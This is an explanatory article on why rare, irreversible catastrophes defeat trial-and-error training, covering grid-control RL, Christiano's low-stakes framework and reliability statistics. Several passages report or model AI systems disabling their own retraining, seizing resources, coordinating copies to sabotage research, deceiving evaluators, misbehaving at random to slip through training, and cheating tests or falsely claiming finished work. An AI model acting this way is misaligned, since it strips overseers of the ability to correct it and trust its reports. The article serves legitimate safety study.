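# Catastrophes that cannot be learned by trial and error as a problem for aligning advanced AI

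## What is a catastrophe that cannot be learned by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so that actions with good scores become more likely. It needs failures to learn what not to do, and for many tasks those failures do little harm. A robot arm, for example, can drop a thousand cups while learning to pick them up. But a system that runs a national power grid cannot learn by destroying the grid, because the first failure would already be the disaster its operators wanted to avoid.

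AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it, treat catastrophes that cannot be learned by trial and error as a distinct problem. The electric grid is a realistic example, since operators in the United States and elsewhere already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, an article from the American research organisation RAND. Safety researchers worry most about systems that are more general than a grid controller, but those systems pose the same difficulty.

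### How a failure becomes a correction

Robotic grasping shows trial and error working as intended. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had between 6 and 14 robot arms try to pick up household and office objects from bins. The arms made about 800,000 attempts in two months. The robots judged their own attempts by checking whether the gripper had closed all the way and by comparing pictures of the bin from before and after they let go of whatever they held. People only had to swap the objects and switch the system on.

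At first the arms moved at random and picked something up on 10 to 30% of their tries. Random attempts made up about half of the data, so the arms must have failed roughly 300,000 times in that half alone. Each failure helped train a neural network that took a camera image and a proposed movement and estimated the probability that the movement would end in a successful grasp. When the network predicted success but the gripper came up empty, training adjusted the network's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that it would give similar movements in similar scenes a lower probability. To choose a movement, the robot drew 64 candidates at random, kept the 6 with the highest predicted chance of success, drew new candidates close to those, and went through this three times.

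The robot improved as it trained on more attempts. After training on roughly the first eighth of the data, it failed on 52.5% of its first ten picks from a bin of unfamiliar objects. After training on all of the data, it failed on 10%. Some of the improvement came because the later attempts were also longer and more often successful.

A system's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action, given what it observes. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, which in this example is a single attempt to grasp. The *reward* is the score, here 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one. *Training* is the period in which results change the policy, and *deployment* is the period in which people use the system. Developers often freeze the parameters before deployment, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out, so mistakes the system makes in use do not change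 them.

The same scheme exists for power grids, in simulation. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, worked with grid operators on a set of training tasks in which an episode is a month of operation in steps of five minutes, which comes to more than 8,000 decisions. At each step the policy can reroute power by switching connections or, in some tasks, change the output of generators. The reward for a step is a weighted sum:

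R = α·R_survive + β·R_overload + η·R_cost

R_survive is a bonus for keeping the grid running. R_overload is positive while the lines have spare capacity and negative when they carry too much. R_cost is a penalty for energy losses and the expense of changing generator output. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

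If supply falls short of demand, or part of the grid loses its connection to the rest, the episode ends and the learner gets no reward for the remaining steps. The formula includes no separate penalty for the blackout, and the next episode begins with an intact grid. Marchesini and colleagues also offer stricter versions of the tasks, which penalize every such failure and count a policy as safe only if none occur.

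The task was hard even though failures did no harm. On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, PPO, a widely used algorithm, kept the power on for an average of 74% of the month. On the larger grids, no standard algorithm exceeded 29%, even with human operators' rules of thumb built in, though each had only 48 hours of computing time.

Both examples depend largely on the fresh start after each episode. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compared simulated learners that start afresh after every episode with learners that must carry on from wherever they ended up. As the researchers made the environment less reversible, every learner without resets got stuck in a state it could not leave, including those designed for safety, while the learners with resets kept learning. Operators can restart a real grid after a blackout, but they cannot undo the harm people suffered during it.

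### Two definitions of catastrophe

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. When he turns the idea into a learning problem, he adds that a record of the system's behaviour should count as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in circumstances it could fairly have been expected to handle. A blackout that no controller could have prevented, for example, would not count against the controller.

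*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" to mean "any kind of irreparable harm", whether the event is small or large. A serious medical error, a crashed robotic vehicle and a discriminatory prison sentence all count. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), explains why it matters whether harm can be repaired: a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Most learning algorithms assume that enough good results later will outweigh any bad result now.

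The definitions mostly agree about which events matter, but they disagree on some cases. Read literally, the Berkeley definition would count a smashed cup as a catastrophe because it is beyond repair, even though nobody minds losing a cup while training a robot. Plaut and colleagues avoid this by describing their smaller incidents as "still unacceptable", which brings back something close to Christiano's test. Conversely, a country might recover fully from a long blackout and still refuse to accept one in order to train a controller. For the learning problem, a catastrophe is an outcome so bad, or so hard to reverse, that it must not happen even once. This standard does not depend on scale, so a single death can meet it, as can the loss of human control over advanced AI, which the 2025 paper lists among the risks that motivate its work.

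### Why the experience is missing

A system can lack experience of a failure because the failure would be too harmful to allow. People may know what the failure would look like, as grid operators know what a blackout looks like, and still have no acceptable way of producing one for the system to learn from. Plaut and colleagues reduce the problem to a puzzle they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two available actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which from what it has observed. It can find out only by trying one, and it cannot undo a wrong choice. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result here without another source of information.

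A failure can also be missing from the training data even when it would do little harm, because the situation that causes it never comes up. All the grasping attempts in the 2016 experiment took place on flat surfaces, and Levine and colleagues warned that their robot was unlikely to do well on shelves or in narrow cubbyholes. They could have let the arms practice on a shelf for a week, but the training did not include this, so the network could not learn from the mistakes it would have made there. With a robot arm, this is a nuisance that more varied practice can fix. It becomes dangerous when a mistake in the missing situation would do irreparable harm, because the developers may not know that anything is missing.

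On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost all power in a blackout that did not involve AI. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the official inquiry from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another, a sequence that had never been part of a blackout in the continental grid. The expert panel attributed the blackout to a combination of interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, rather than a single cause. A controller trained on every earlier blackout in that grid would have had no example of this kind to learn from. RAND raises the same concern about AI on the American grid, where a system might act erratically in a natural disaster or another emergency that is poorly represented in its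 training data.

The usual answer to both difficulties is to practise somewhere safe. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, the oil company Aramco and the engineering firm Yokogawa trained reinforcement-learning controllers in a detailed simulator before using them on the live plant, and they left the existing safety interlocks in place. This account comes from Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, a trade-press article that largely follows what the companies themselves say. In a simulator, a controller can fail as often as its designers like without damaging the real plant, and what it learns carries over to the extent that the two behave alike.

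Simulated power grids still bear only a limited resemblance to real ones. The grids in *RL2Grid* have between 14 and 118 substations, while real operators may have to manage hundreds or thousands of connection points. The data on supply and demand are realistic but synthetic. The simulator disconnects an overloaded line after a short delay, whereas human operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes the gap between test cases and real grids as a significant challenge.

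A simulator contains only the emergencies that somebody thought to include. *RL2Grid* lists scheduled maintenance and the random loss of a line. It does not list a chain of generators disconnecting as the voltage rises, which is what happened in Spain, so a policy could train for a million simulated months without encountering one. Simulation can therefore make mistakes harmless and still leave out the emergencies a policy needs to learn from. Plaut and colleagues similarly argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its laboratory training did not contain, and that machine-learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. A good simulator is conceivable for a gas plant, which has known equipment and a fairly narrow job. It is much harder to say what a simulator for a general-purpose AI system would have to include.

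### What this has to do with alignment

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned system can still misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. To build such a system, developers have to find a good objective, meaning a score that rewards the right behaviour, and produce a model that reliably pursues it, including in situations that training did not cover. Researchers often call these tasks outer and inner alignment, although they do not always draw the line between them in the same place. Finding a good objective is hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives conditions under which virtually any objective that scores outcomes will lead a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe.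 Even if developers find a good objective, the system they train on it may pursue a different one. Christiano compares this to human beings, whom evolution optimised for reproductive fitness but who mostly do not try to maximise it.

Failures that never occur in training are a problem even when developers have specified the objective correctly. Suppose the designers of a grid controller make its objective match their intent by adding an enormous penalty for the kind of blackout that struck Spain. If no such blackout occurs in any training episode, the penalty adds zero to every episode's score. A policy that would cause the blackout can then score the same as one that would prevent it, which leaves the training procedure no basis for selecting the safe one. The system may still learn some caution from any milder voltage problems it encounters and apply it to the severe case, but the penalty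 does not ensure that it will.

If a few bad decisions cannot do much harm, developers can tolerate a failure that is missing from the training data. They can wait until it occurs in use, add it to the data and train the system again. If one decision can cause a catastrophe, that correction comes too late. The system has to behave well the first time, relying on something other than its own experience of failing.

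## What separates low-stakes from high-stakes failures?

In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed a way to distinguish failures that developers can safely correct afterwards from those they must prevent. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, one or a few decisions can cause a catastrophe.

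The stakes depend on the setting as well as the mistake. Suppose an AI grid controller opens the wrong switch. If it controls one neighbourhood and engineers are nearby, some homes lose power for an hour and the developers gain a training example. If it controls a national grid, the same error might start a blackout.

Christiano wanted a part of the alignment problem that he could work on separately. He thought outer alignment, or finding a good objective, was too vague, partly because it leaves open how the objective should treat situations that never come up in training. If the stakes are low, the objective only has to reward the right behaviour on decisions the system actually faces. Christiano hoped that solving this easier problem would help with the harder, high-stakes one, but he did not claim that the stakes will be low for advanced AI.

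### The definition in symbols

The system makes T decisions in sequence, receiving an input x[t] and producing an output y[t] at each step t from 1 to T. Utility is a number for how well things turn out. U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step.

The bound ρ (rho) limits how much U[t](y) can differ between outputs. It is the most harm one bad decision can do if an aligned system takes over immediately afterwards. The latency, k, is the delay, counted in decisions, before new data can affect behaviour. Developers have time to train the system on everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k.

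The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). This shortfall is called *regret*. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, and T is the number of decisions. Because the bound grows with the square root of T, a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times as much total loss, so the allowed average loss per decision shrinks over time.

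### Why retraining would be enough

Christiano's argument begins by dividing the regret into single decisions. With three decisions, it starts from the expected outcome if an aligned system makes all of them, then has the real system make the first, then the first two, then all three. Each step hands one more decision to the real system, so it changes the expected outcome by at most ρ. The three changes add up to the regret, so developers can reduce it by making each decision closer to the one an aligned system would have made in the same position.

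Suppose the developers have a perfect objective, one that gives the exact value of U[t](y) for any output. They can then score the system's decisions during use and keep training it on those scores, which is called online training. They do not have to predict which difficult decisions will arise.

This handles *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs seen in training and those seen in use. For example, when new solar farms change the flow of power through a grid, a controller may perform badly for a while, then adapt by training on its mistakes. Since each mistake does little harm, the whole period of adaptation does little harm too. The remaining problem is finding an objective that scores decisions correctly.

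A numerical example shows how much depends on ρ. Suppose everything at stake is worth 1 and the constant factor in the O is also 1. One decision can lose at most 0.00001, retraining lags by 10 decisions, and the system makes 10,000 decisions. The bound is then 0.00001 × 10 × 100 = 0.01, or 1% of the total. Without any learning, the loss could have reached 10% if every decision were as bad as possible.

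If one decision can instead cause a loss of 0.01, the bound becomes 0.01 × 10 × 100 = 10. This is ten times the total that can be lost, so a system that destroys everything still meets the bound. Retraining after every decision would lower the bound only to 1, which still permits a total loss.

### Gaps in the argument

The mathematical guarantee covers fewer kinds of learner than people want to use. Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each reducing the error on some examples. The regret of this method grows with √T if the loss, the measure of error, is *convex*. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl when plotted against the parameters, so downhill steps lead towards the lowest point. The loss of a neural network is far more irregular, and no comparable proof exists for it.

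Christiano still expects something similar to hold. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best possible network, it should limit both aligned and unaligned models, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method also has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks that explanation would supply most of what a regret bound needs. He called this reasoning heuristic and said he would revise it if experiments suggested otherwise. One reader questioned the comparison, arguing that if people or another kind of system would otherwise do the work, developers should want to know how much worse the AI is than that alternative, even if training could not have found a better network.

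Also, nobody can calculate U[t](y) exactly, because the effects of a decision may take years to appear. Christiano accepts the weaker aim of doing as well as the aligned model, as far as anyone can tell when the decision is made.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) gives a version of the bound that allows for an imperfect objective, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the largest share of answers that may still be wrong once the system is about as good as its training rewards it for being. Further training does not remove these errors, because the objective does not penalize them.

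Suppose ε′ is 1% in the low-stakes example above. Over 10,000 decisions, the flawed objective adds 0.001 to the bound, a tenth of what adaptation adds. Over a million decisions, each adds 0.1, and beyond that the flawed objective adds more. Retraining can make the contribution from adaptation small relative to the length of use, but not the contribution from mistakes that the objective rewards.

### When the system can raise the stakes

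The low-stakes assumption holds only if all the AI systems in the world, taken together, cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from people. If they try to do either slowly, developers can keep collecting data and training them until their behaviour changes.

A system that can disable its own retraining breaks the assumption through k, because the delay before the next correction becomes unlimited. The assumption can also fail through ρ if a system can seize resources. If it takes over the computers its developers depend on, even a perfectly aligned successor may be unable to recover them, so one decision accounts for a large part of everything at stake. The bound still holds mathematically, but it is too large to rule out any outcome.

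Buhl and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked out what it might take to keep the stakes low. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent doing research inside an AI company. For a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Throughout, they train the agent on judgements of its actions.

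Sabotaging the research would take some minimum number of bad actions, which Buhl and colleagues call Z. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes about ten errors, so the developers need good reason to believe that Z is well above ten. They cannot assume that the errors fall at random, so they have to treat every error as if a hostile agent had picked it to do the most damage.

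The agent could defeat this plan by switching off its retraining or interfering with the reset. Separate copies might also coordinate, so that their errors add up from one run to the next. Buhl and colleagues expect that the low-stakes claim "probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems". For those systems, they suggest, among other ideas, judging many candidate actions before the agent carries any out. They think this might keep the error rate down, but the remaining errors would still be dangerous.

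Daniel Ziegler, whose team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran an experiment on preventing rare failures, uses Christiano's distinction. In the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, he told the host, Daniel Filan, that alignment is hard mainly because people struggle to judge what a powerful system does and because the stakes are high. Filan illustrated the first problem with a robot chief executive at Amazon. The company wants to reward decisions that raise its long-run profit, but it cannot tell which ones do.

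Ziegler then supposed that researchers had solved this and could perfectly score every action in training. The scoring might require many runs of the AI or the advice of many people, so developers could not do it for every action after deployment. They would need a system that acts correctly without being checked each time. A capable system with some influence over the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions.

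Filan asked where this scheme places a deceptive system, one that behaves well in training and pursues another goal later. Ziegler placed it mainly on the high-stakes side, because a system can score perfectly in training and still be deceptive. But if the overseers judge poorly, such a system can also fool them during training. The two problems can therefore make each other worse, even though researchers can study them separately.

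### Disaster in small pieces

AI systems can be dangerous even when each of their decisions is low-stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. No single AI decision in that world could do much harm, but the AI systems could still do enormous damage if people did not understand what the pieces added up to.

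In the example above, one decision can lose at most 0.00001 of the total, so losing everything would take 100,000 of the worst decisions. Retraining would stop this long before then if the objective scored those decisions as bad. But if the people who set the scores approve of each decision, retraining reinforces the behaviour.

In a separate interview with Filan, Christiano said that his default picture of failure is a world that "will gradually drift off the rails" as people understand less and less of what is happening. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives subordinates instructions that never lead to anything, and who cannot find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

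Slow harm of this kind can also end the low-stakes period. Christiano described a future with 10 billion people and perhaps 100 billion human-level AI systems that do most of the work. If people then discovered that things had been going badly, the systems might already control the machinery needed to hand the work to someone else. Many small decisions would together have made correction impossible.

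### Is the low-stakes problem solved?

A later reviewer of Christiano's essay concluded that existing techniques are good enough to count low-stakes alignment as solved, though nowhere near formally proven. On this view, outer alignment is mostly solved too. The reviewer also pointed out that stories of AI disaster now rely more on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly and irreversibly. Researchers might have lost interest in the gradual case because it is solved, but they might equally have come to find the abrupt case more frightening.

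Models' behavior offers better support for the optimistic view. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how closely they follow their developers' specification, but it warns that the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability. *Alignment is not solved* recalls that some earlier models developed bad habits, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to rig the tests of its own code, but concludes that the problem increasingly looks solvable.

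The disagreement is largely about whether people can still judge the work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes outer alignment as the task of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and says that overseeing less intelligent systems should not be that hard. Good results with models that people can supervise are therefore weak evidence about models that people cannot supervise. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* includes the similar judgement that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman.

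*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is deciding from a large body of research whether the next AI system is safe to use. Ten papers suggesting that it is safe would look like strong evidence, but if they all rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, they may provide little more evidence than one. Someone who doesn't notice that the papers share a theory will be far too confident that the system is safe.

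More human feedback does not solve this problem. Training rewards work that human raters approve of, so the remaining errors are the ones raters tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues report "minimal progress" on training systems to do such tasks reliably. They are less worried about distribution shift, partly because developers can keep training a system on data from its use. Both points support Christiano's view that retraining can handle changing inputs and that the objective is the main difficulty, and they count against the reviewer's view that the objective is mostly solved.

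*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that at least some AI safety research is harder to evaluate than work in other fields where evaluation is a problem. The low-stakes problem could therefore be close to solved for routine office work and remain open for safety research.

The proposed remedy is *scalable oversight*, a family of methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge. In one method, *debate*, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person decides who has the better case. Proponents hope that a person can judge one disputed step even when the whole answer is too hard to judge. Buhl and colleagues cite experiments in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. So far, debate has not shown the same benefit where that gap in information was small or absent. Buhl and colleagues describe their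 own safety argument, which relies on debate, as "not strong with current techniques".

More recent surveys reach similar conclusions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, and that scoring each step of a system's reasoning has worked mainly in mathematics and programming, where individual steps often have verifiable answers. The survey considers it premature to rank oversight methods for agents in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

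Models also still cheat on tasks that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These numbers are weak evidence against the reviewer, because the failures were tolerable and the developers could see them and train against them, which is how low-stakes alignment is supposed to work.

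In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes long, difficult projects on which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 left parts unfinished, implied that the work was complete and played down the problems. This happened mostly on tasks that a program could not easily check. When he asked a second copy of the AI to review the work, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced it that the first copy had succeeded. His best explanation is that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded work for looking good.

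Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own use of AI, which he says involves harder tasks and less close supervision than most people's. He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. Developers can retrain on those tasks as often as they like, but they do not yet have a reliable score to train on.

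## Why does training on average performance miss rare catastrophes?

Even if developers have a score that reliably marks every catastrophe as terrible, training can still miss a catastrophe that is rare enough. Ordinary training optimizes *average-case performance*, the expected score over the inputs a system usually receives, using an estimate from a limited number of attempts. Those attempts may give developers no information about *worst-case performance*, the score on the input where the system does worst.

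Suppose each action a grid controller takes has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout. If its developers train it for 100,000 episodes of one action each, the chance that they see no blackout is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. If operators then let it take ten million actions, a hundred times as many, with the same risk per action, they should expect about ten blackouts, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000.

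### Why a larger penalty does not help

The developers could try to fix this by penalizing blackouts more heavily. With a penalty of a million points, a one-in-a-million risk of a blackout lowers an action's average score by 1 point. If a risky way of switching lines saves energy worth half a point compared with a safe way, the safe way correctly gets the better average score.

Almost every action incurs no penalty, and about one in a million incurs a penalty of a million points. The average penalty is therefore about 1 point per action, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around their average, is about 1,000. For a penalty L with probability p, the average is Lp and the standard deviation is L√(p(1 − p)). The ratio of the standard deviation to the average is roughly 1/√p, which doesn't depend on L. Making the penalty ten times as large therefore makes both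 the average and the noise ten times as large.

If the controller tries the risky action 100,000 times, there is a 90% chance that no blackout occurs, which makes the action look half a point better than the safe one. In most of the remaining cases one blackout occurs, and the action appears to cost 10 points each time instead of 1. These errors cancel out over many training runs, but the developers may do only one. To measure the cost to within about 10%, they would need around 100 million risky actions, which would cause about 100 blackouts.

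*Policy-gradient* methods, such as PPO, also train in batches, updating the policy after each batch of actions using only the results from that batch. With batches of 4,000 actions, about 249 out of 250 contain no blackout, so the penalty has no effect on those updates. In the remaining batch, the average penalty is 250 points, far above the true average of 1. PPO, like some other algorithms, limits how far one batch can move the policy. This is meant to keep training stable, but it also prevents one batch with a blackout from fully making up for hundreds without one.

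Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, studied this difficulty in a simulated agent looking for a partner to cooperate with. At each step the agent met either a possible partner or someone who would never cooperate, and it could earn at most one reward per episode. When every encounter was with a possible partner, PPO did about as well as an evolutionary method, which tests many complete policies and favours the best. As possible partners became rarer, PPO got much worse, whether its network was small or large, while the evolutionary method was unaffected.

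But the experiment's design helped the evolutionary method. Ecoffet and colleagues lengthened the episodes as partners became rarer, so that an agent would still meet 100 possible partners, on average, in a full episode. Without that adjustment, many trials would have contained no important events, and no method of comparing policies could have learned from them.

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) also identifies the scarcity of extreme losses as the main obstacle. Its algorithm uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small results, to approximate the risk of very large losses. The algorithm did better in numerical experiments than common methods that rely on the observed losses alone, and the paper applies it to managing the risk of a financial option. Financial losses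 come in every size, so large ones can help estimate the risk of still larger ones. But the data may contain no milder version of a blackout that begins with a sequence of events nobody has seen.

### What a clean test record can establish

After training, developers can test the system without changing it and count the failures. If there are none, a simple calculation limits how high the failure rate could be. A system with failure rate π gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of π that makes this probability 5%:

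(1 − π)^n = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical studies in which no patient has the side effect being studied. The approximation 3/n is known as the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators use it too, and warns that a drug may have a side effect that never appeared in its trials.

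For the grid controller, 100,000 trials without a blackout give an upper limit of 30 blackouts per million actions. The true rate, 1 per million, is within this limit, but the limit also allows 300 blackouts in ten million actions. To lower the limit to 1 per million, the developers need three million trials without a blackout.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show how quickly the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. They imagine a car company that considers one accident caused by its self-driving car worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth using only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, so the company must test it for at least that distance. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the accident rate is that low.

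Another experiment tested a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it still fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test of 10,000 episodes would find no falls about 91% of the time.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, used a Bayesian calculation to ask a more direct question: after n acceptable steps in training, how likely is at least one unacceptable step during m steps of use? Let p be the probability that a step is acceptable. Hubinger starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The chance of n acceptable steps is p^n, so seeing them makes high values of p more plausible, with density (n + 1)p^n. The chance that the next m steps are all acceptable is then the average of p^m:

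∫₀¹ (n + 1)p^n · p^m dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure in use, m/(n + m + 1). The table applies both bounds to a system that will take ten million actions in use.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in use |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 per million | 99% |
| 3 million | 1 per million | 77% |
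| 10 million | 0.3 per million | 50% |
| 1 billion | 0.003 per million | 1% |

Developers therefore need far more trials without a failure than the number of times the system will act once deployed, which Hubinger calls hard to achieve. He also considers the uniform prior conservative, since before any testing it gives a system that fails half the time the same weight as one that almost never fails. Developers with good reason to expect a low failure rate can start from a more favourable prior, but that reason can't come from the tests themselves.

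Disaster is less likely if it takes several failures. Hubinger found that if the chance of at least one failure is ε, the chance of at least d failures is roughly ε^d. A system with a 10% chance of failing at least once would have about a 0.1% chance of failing at least three times. This helps only if people can survive the first two failures.

He also considered a system that wants to misbehave in use but cannot tell use from training. Its best plan is to misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a good chance of getting through training. If it does, its chance of misbehaving at least once in use is m/(n + m), almost the same as before. With 100,000 training steps and ten million steps in use, it would misbehave about once in 2.2 million steps. It would get through training about 95% of the time and then almost certainly misbehave in use.

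### Ultra-high reliability in safety engineering

Engineers met this problem long before modern machine learning, in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined requirements as strict as one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. A system that just meets this standard fails about once every 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that costs rarely allow more than 10 copies.

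Testers can fix each bug they find and project the improvement forward, but reaching very high reliability this way can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be reliable enough for a system that handles ten inputs a second, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

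The calculation gives shorter testing times for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Testing an AI system that makes a few momentous decisions could still take much longer, because testers must also determine whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes much longer than running the program, and it may be the slowest part of testing an advanced AI's difficult decisions. The tests would also need a simulator that reproduces the momentous situations accurately.

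Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that they wrote it in response to requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once per billion hours or cycles. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* summarises their position as the claim that nobody can confirm that software has reached such a level. It adds that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

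A program might contain no serious bugs, but testers could not establish this just by running it and finding no failures. They would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the program works, and developers understand a large neural network much less well than a program that people wrote line by line.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Researchers can observe rare failures directly in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce thousands of refusals and one harmful answer.

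In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that anyone can download, without trying to get around the models' safety training. One request asked how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next piece of text. They then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had another AI model judge which were harmful.

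| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who tested Llama-3.1-8B once per request would have concluded that it handled more than 98% of requests safely. Short tests can also rank models wrongly. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful answers to more.

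The increases in the table probably overstate the effect of repetition, because the single answers and the 10,000 answers were generated with different methods of choosing text. The judge could also have made mistakes, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the model never gave any.

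The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge did better than this. Even if every answer it flagged from that model were a false alarm, its error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000 answers. At that rate, false alarms could explain most of the result for Phi-4 but only about a quarter of the result for Llama-3.1-8B.

A harmful answer to one of these requests is not a catastrophe, and these are fairly small models. But companies' models answer billions of queries a day, so even very rare behaviour will occur. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model with a failure rate of one in a million would give about one harmful answer a day if it received a million queries daily. The requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three.

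### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three and Hubinger's formula both assume independent draws from one distribution, which means that the result of one trial doesn't affect another and that the system meets the same mix of situations in use as in testing. Repeatedly sampling one model on one fixed question fits these assumptions well, but few real uses of AI fit them as closely. In the fixed-question case, failures are random, and developers can learn how common they are by drawing more samples, though they may need an enormous number.

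Test runs can lack independence without anyone noticing. Suppose testers run a grid controller a million times, but on only 1,000 recorded situations, and the controller always responds to the same situation in the same way. The repeats add no information, so the testers have only 1,000 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, a thousand times higher than it would be with a million independent trials.

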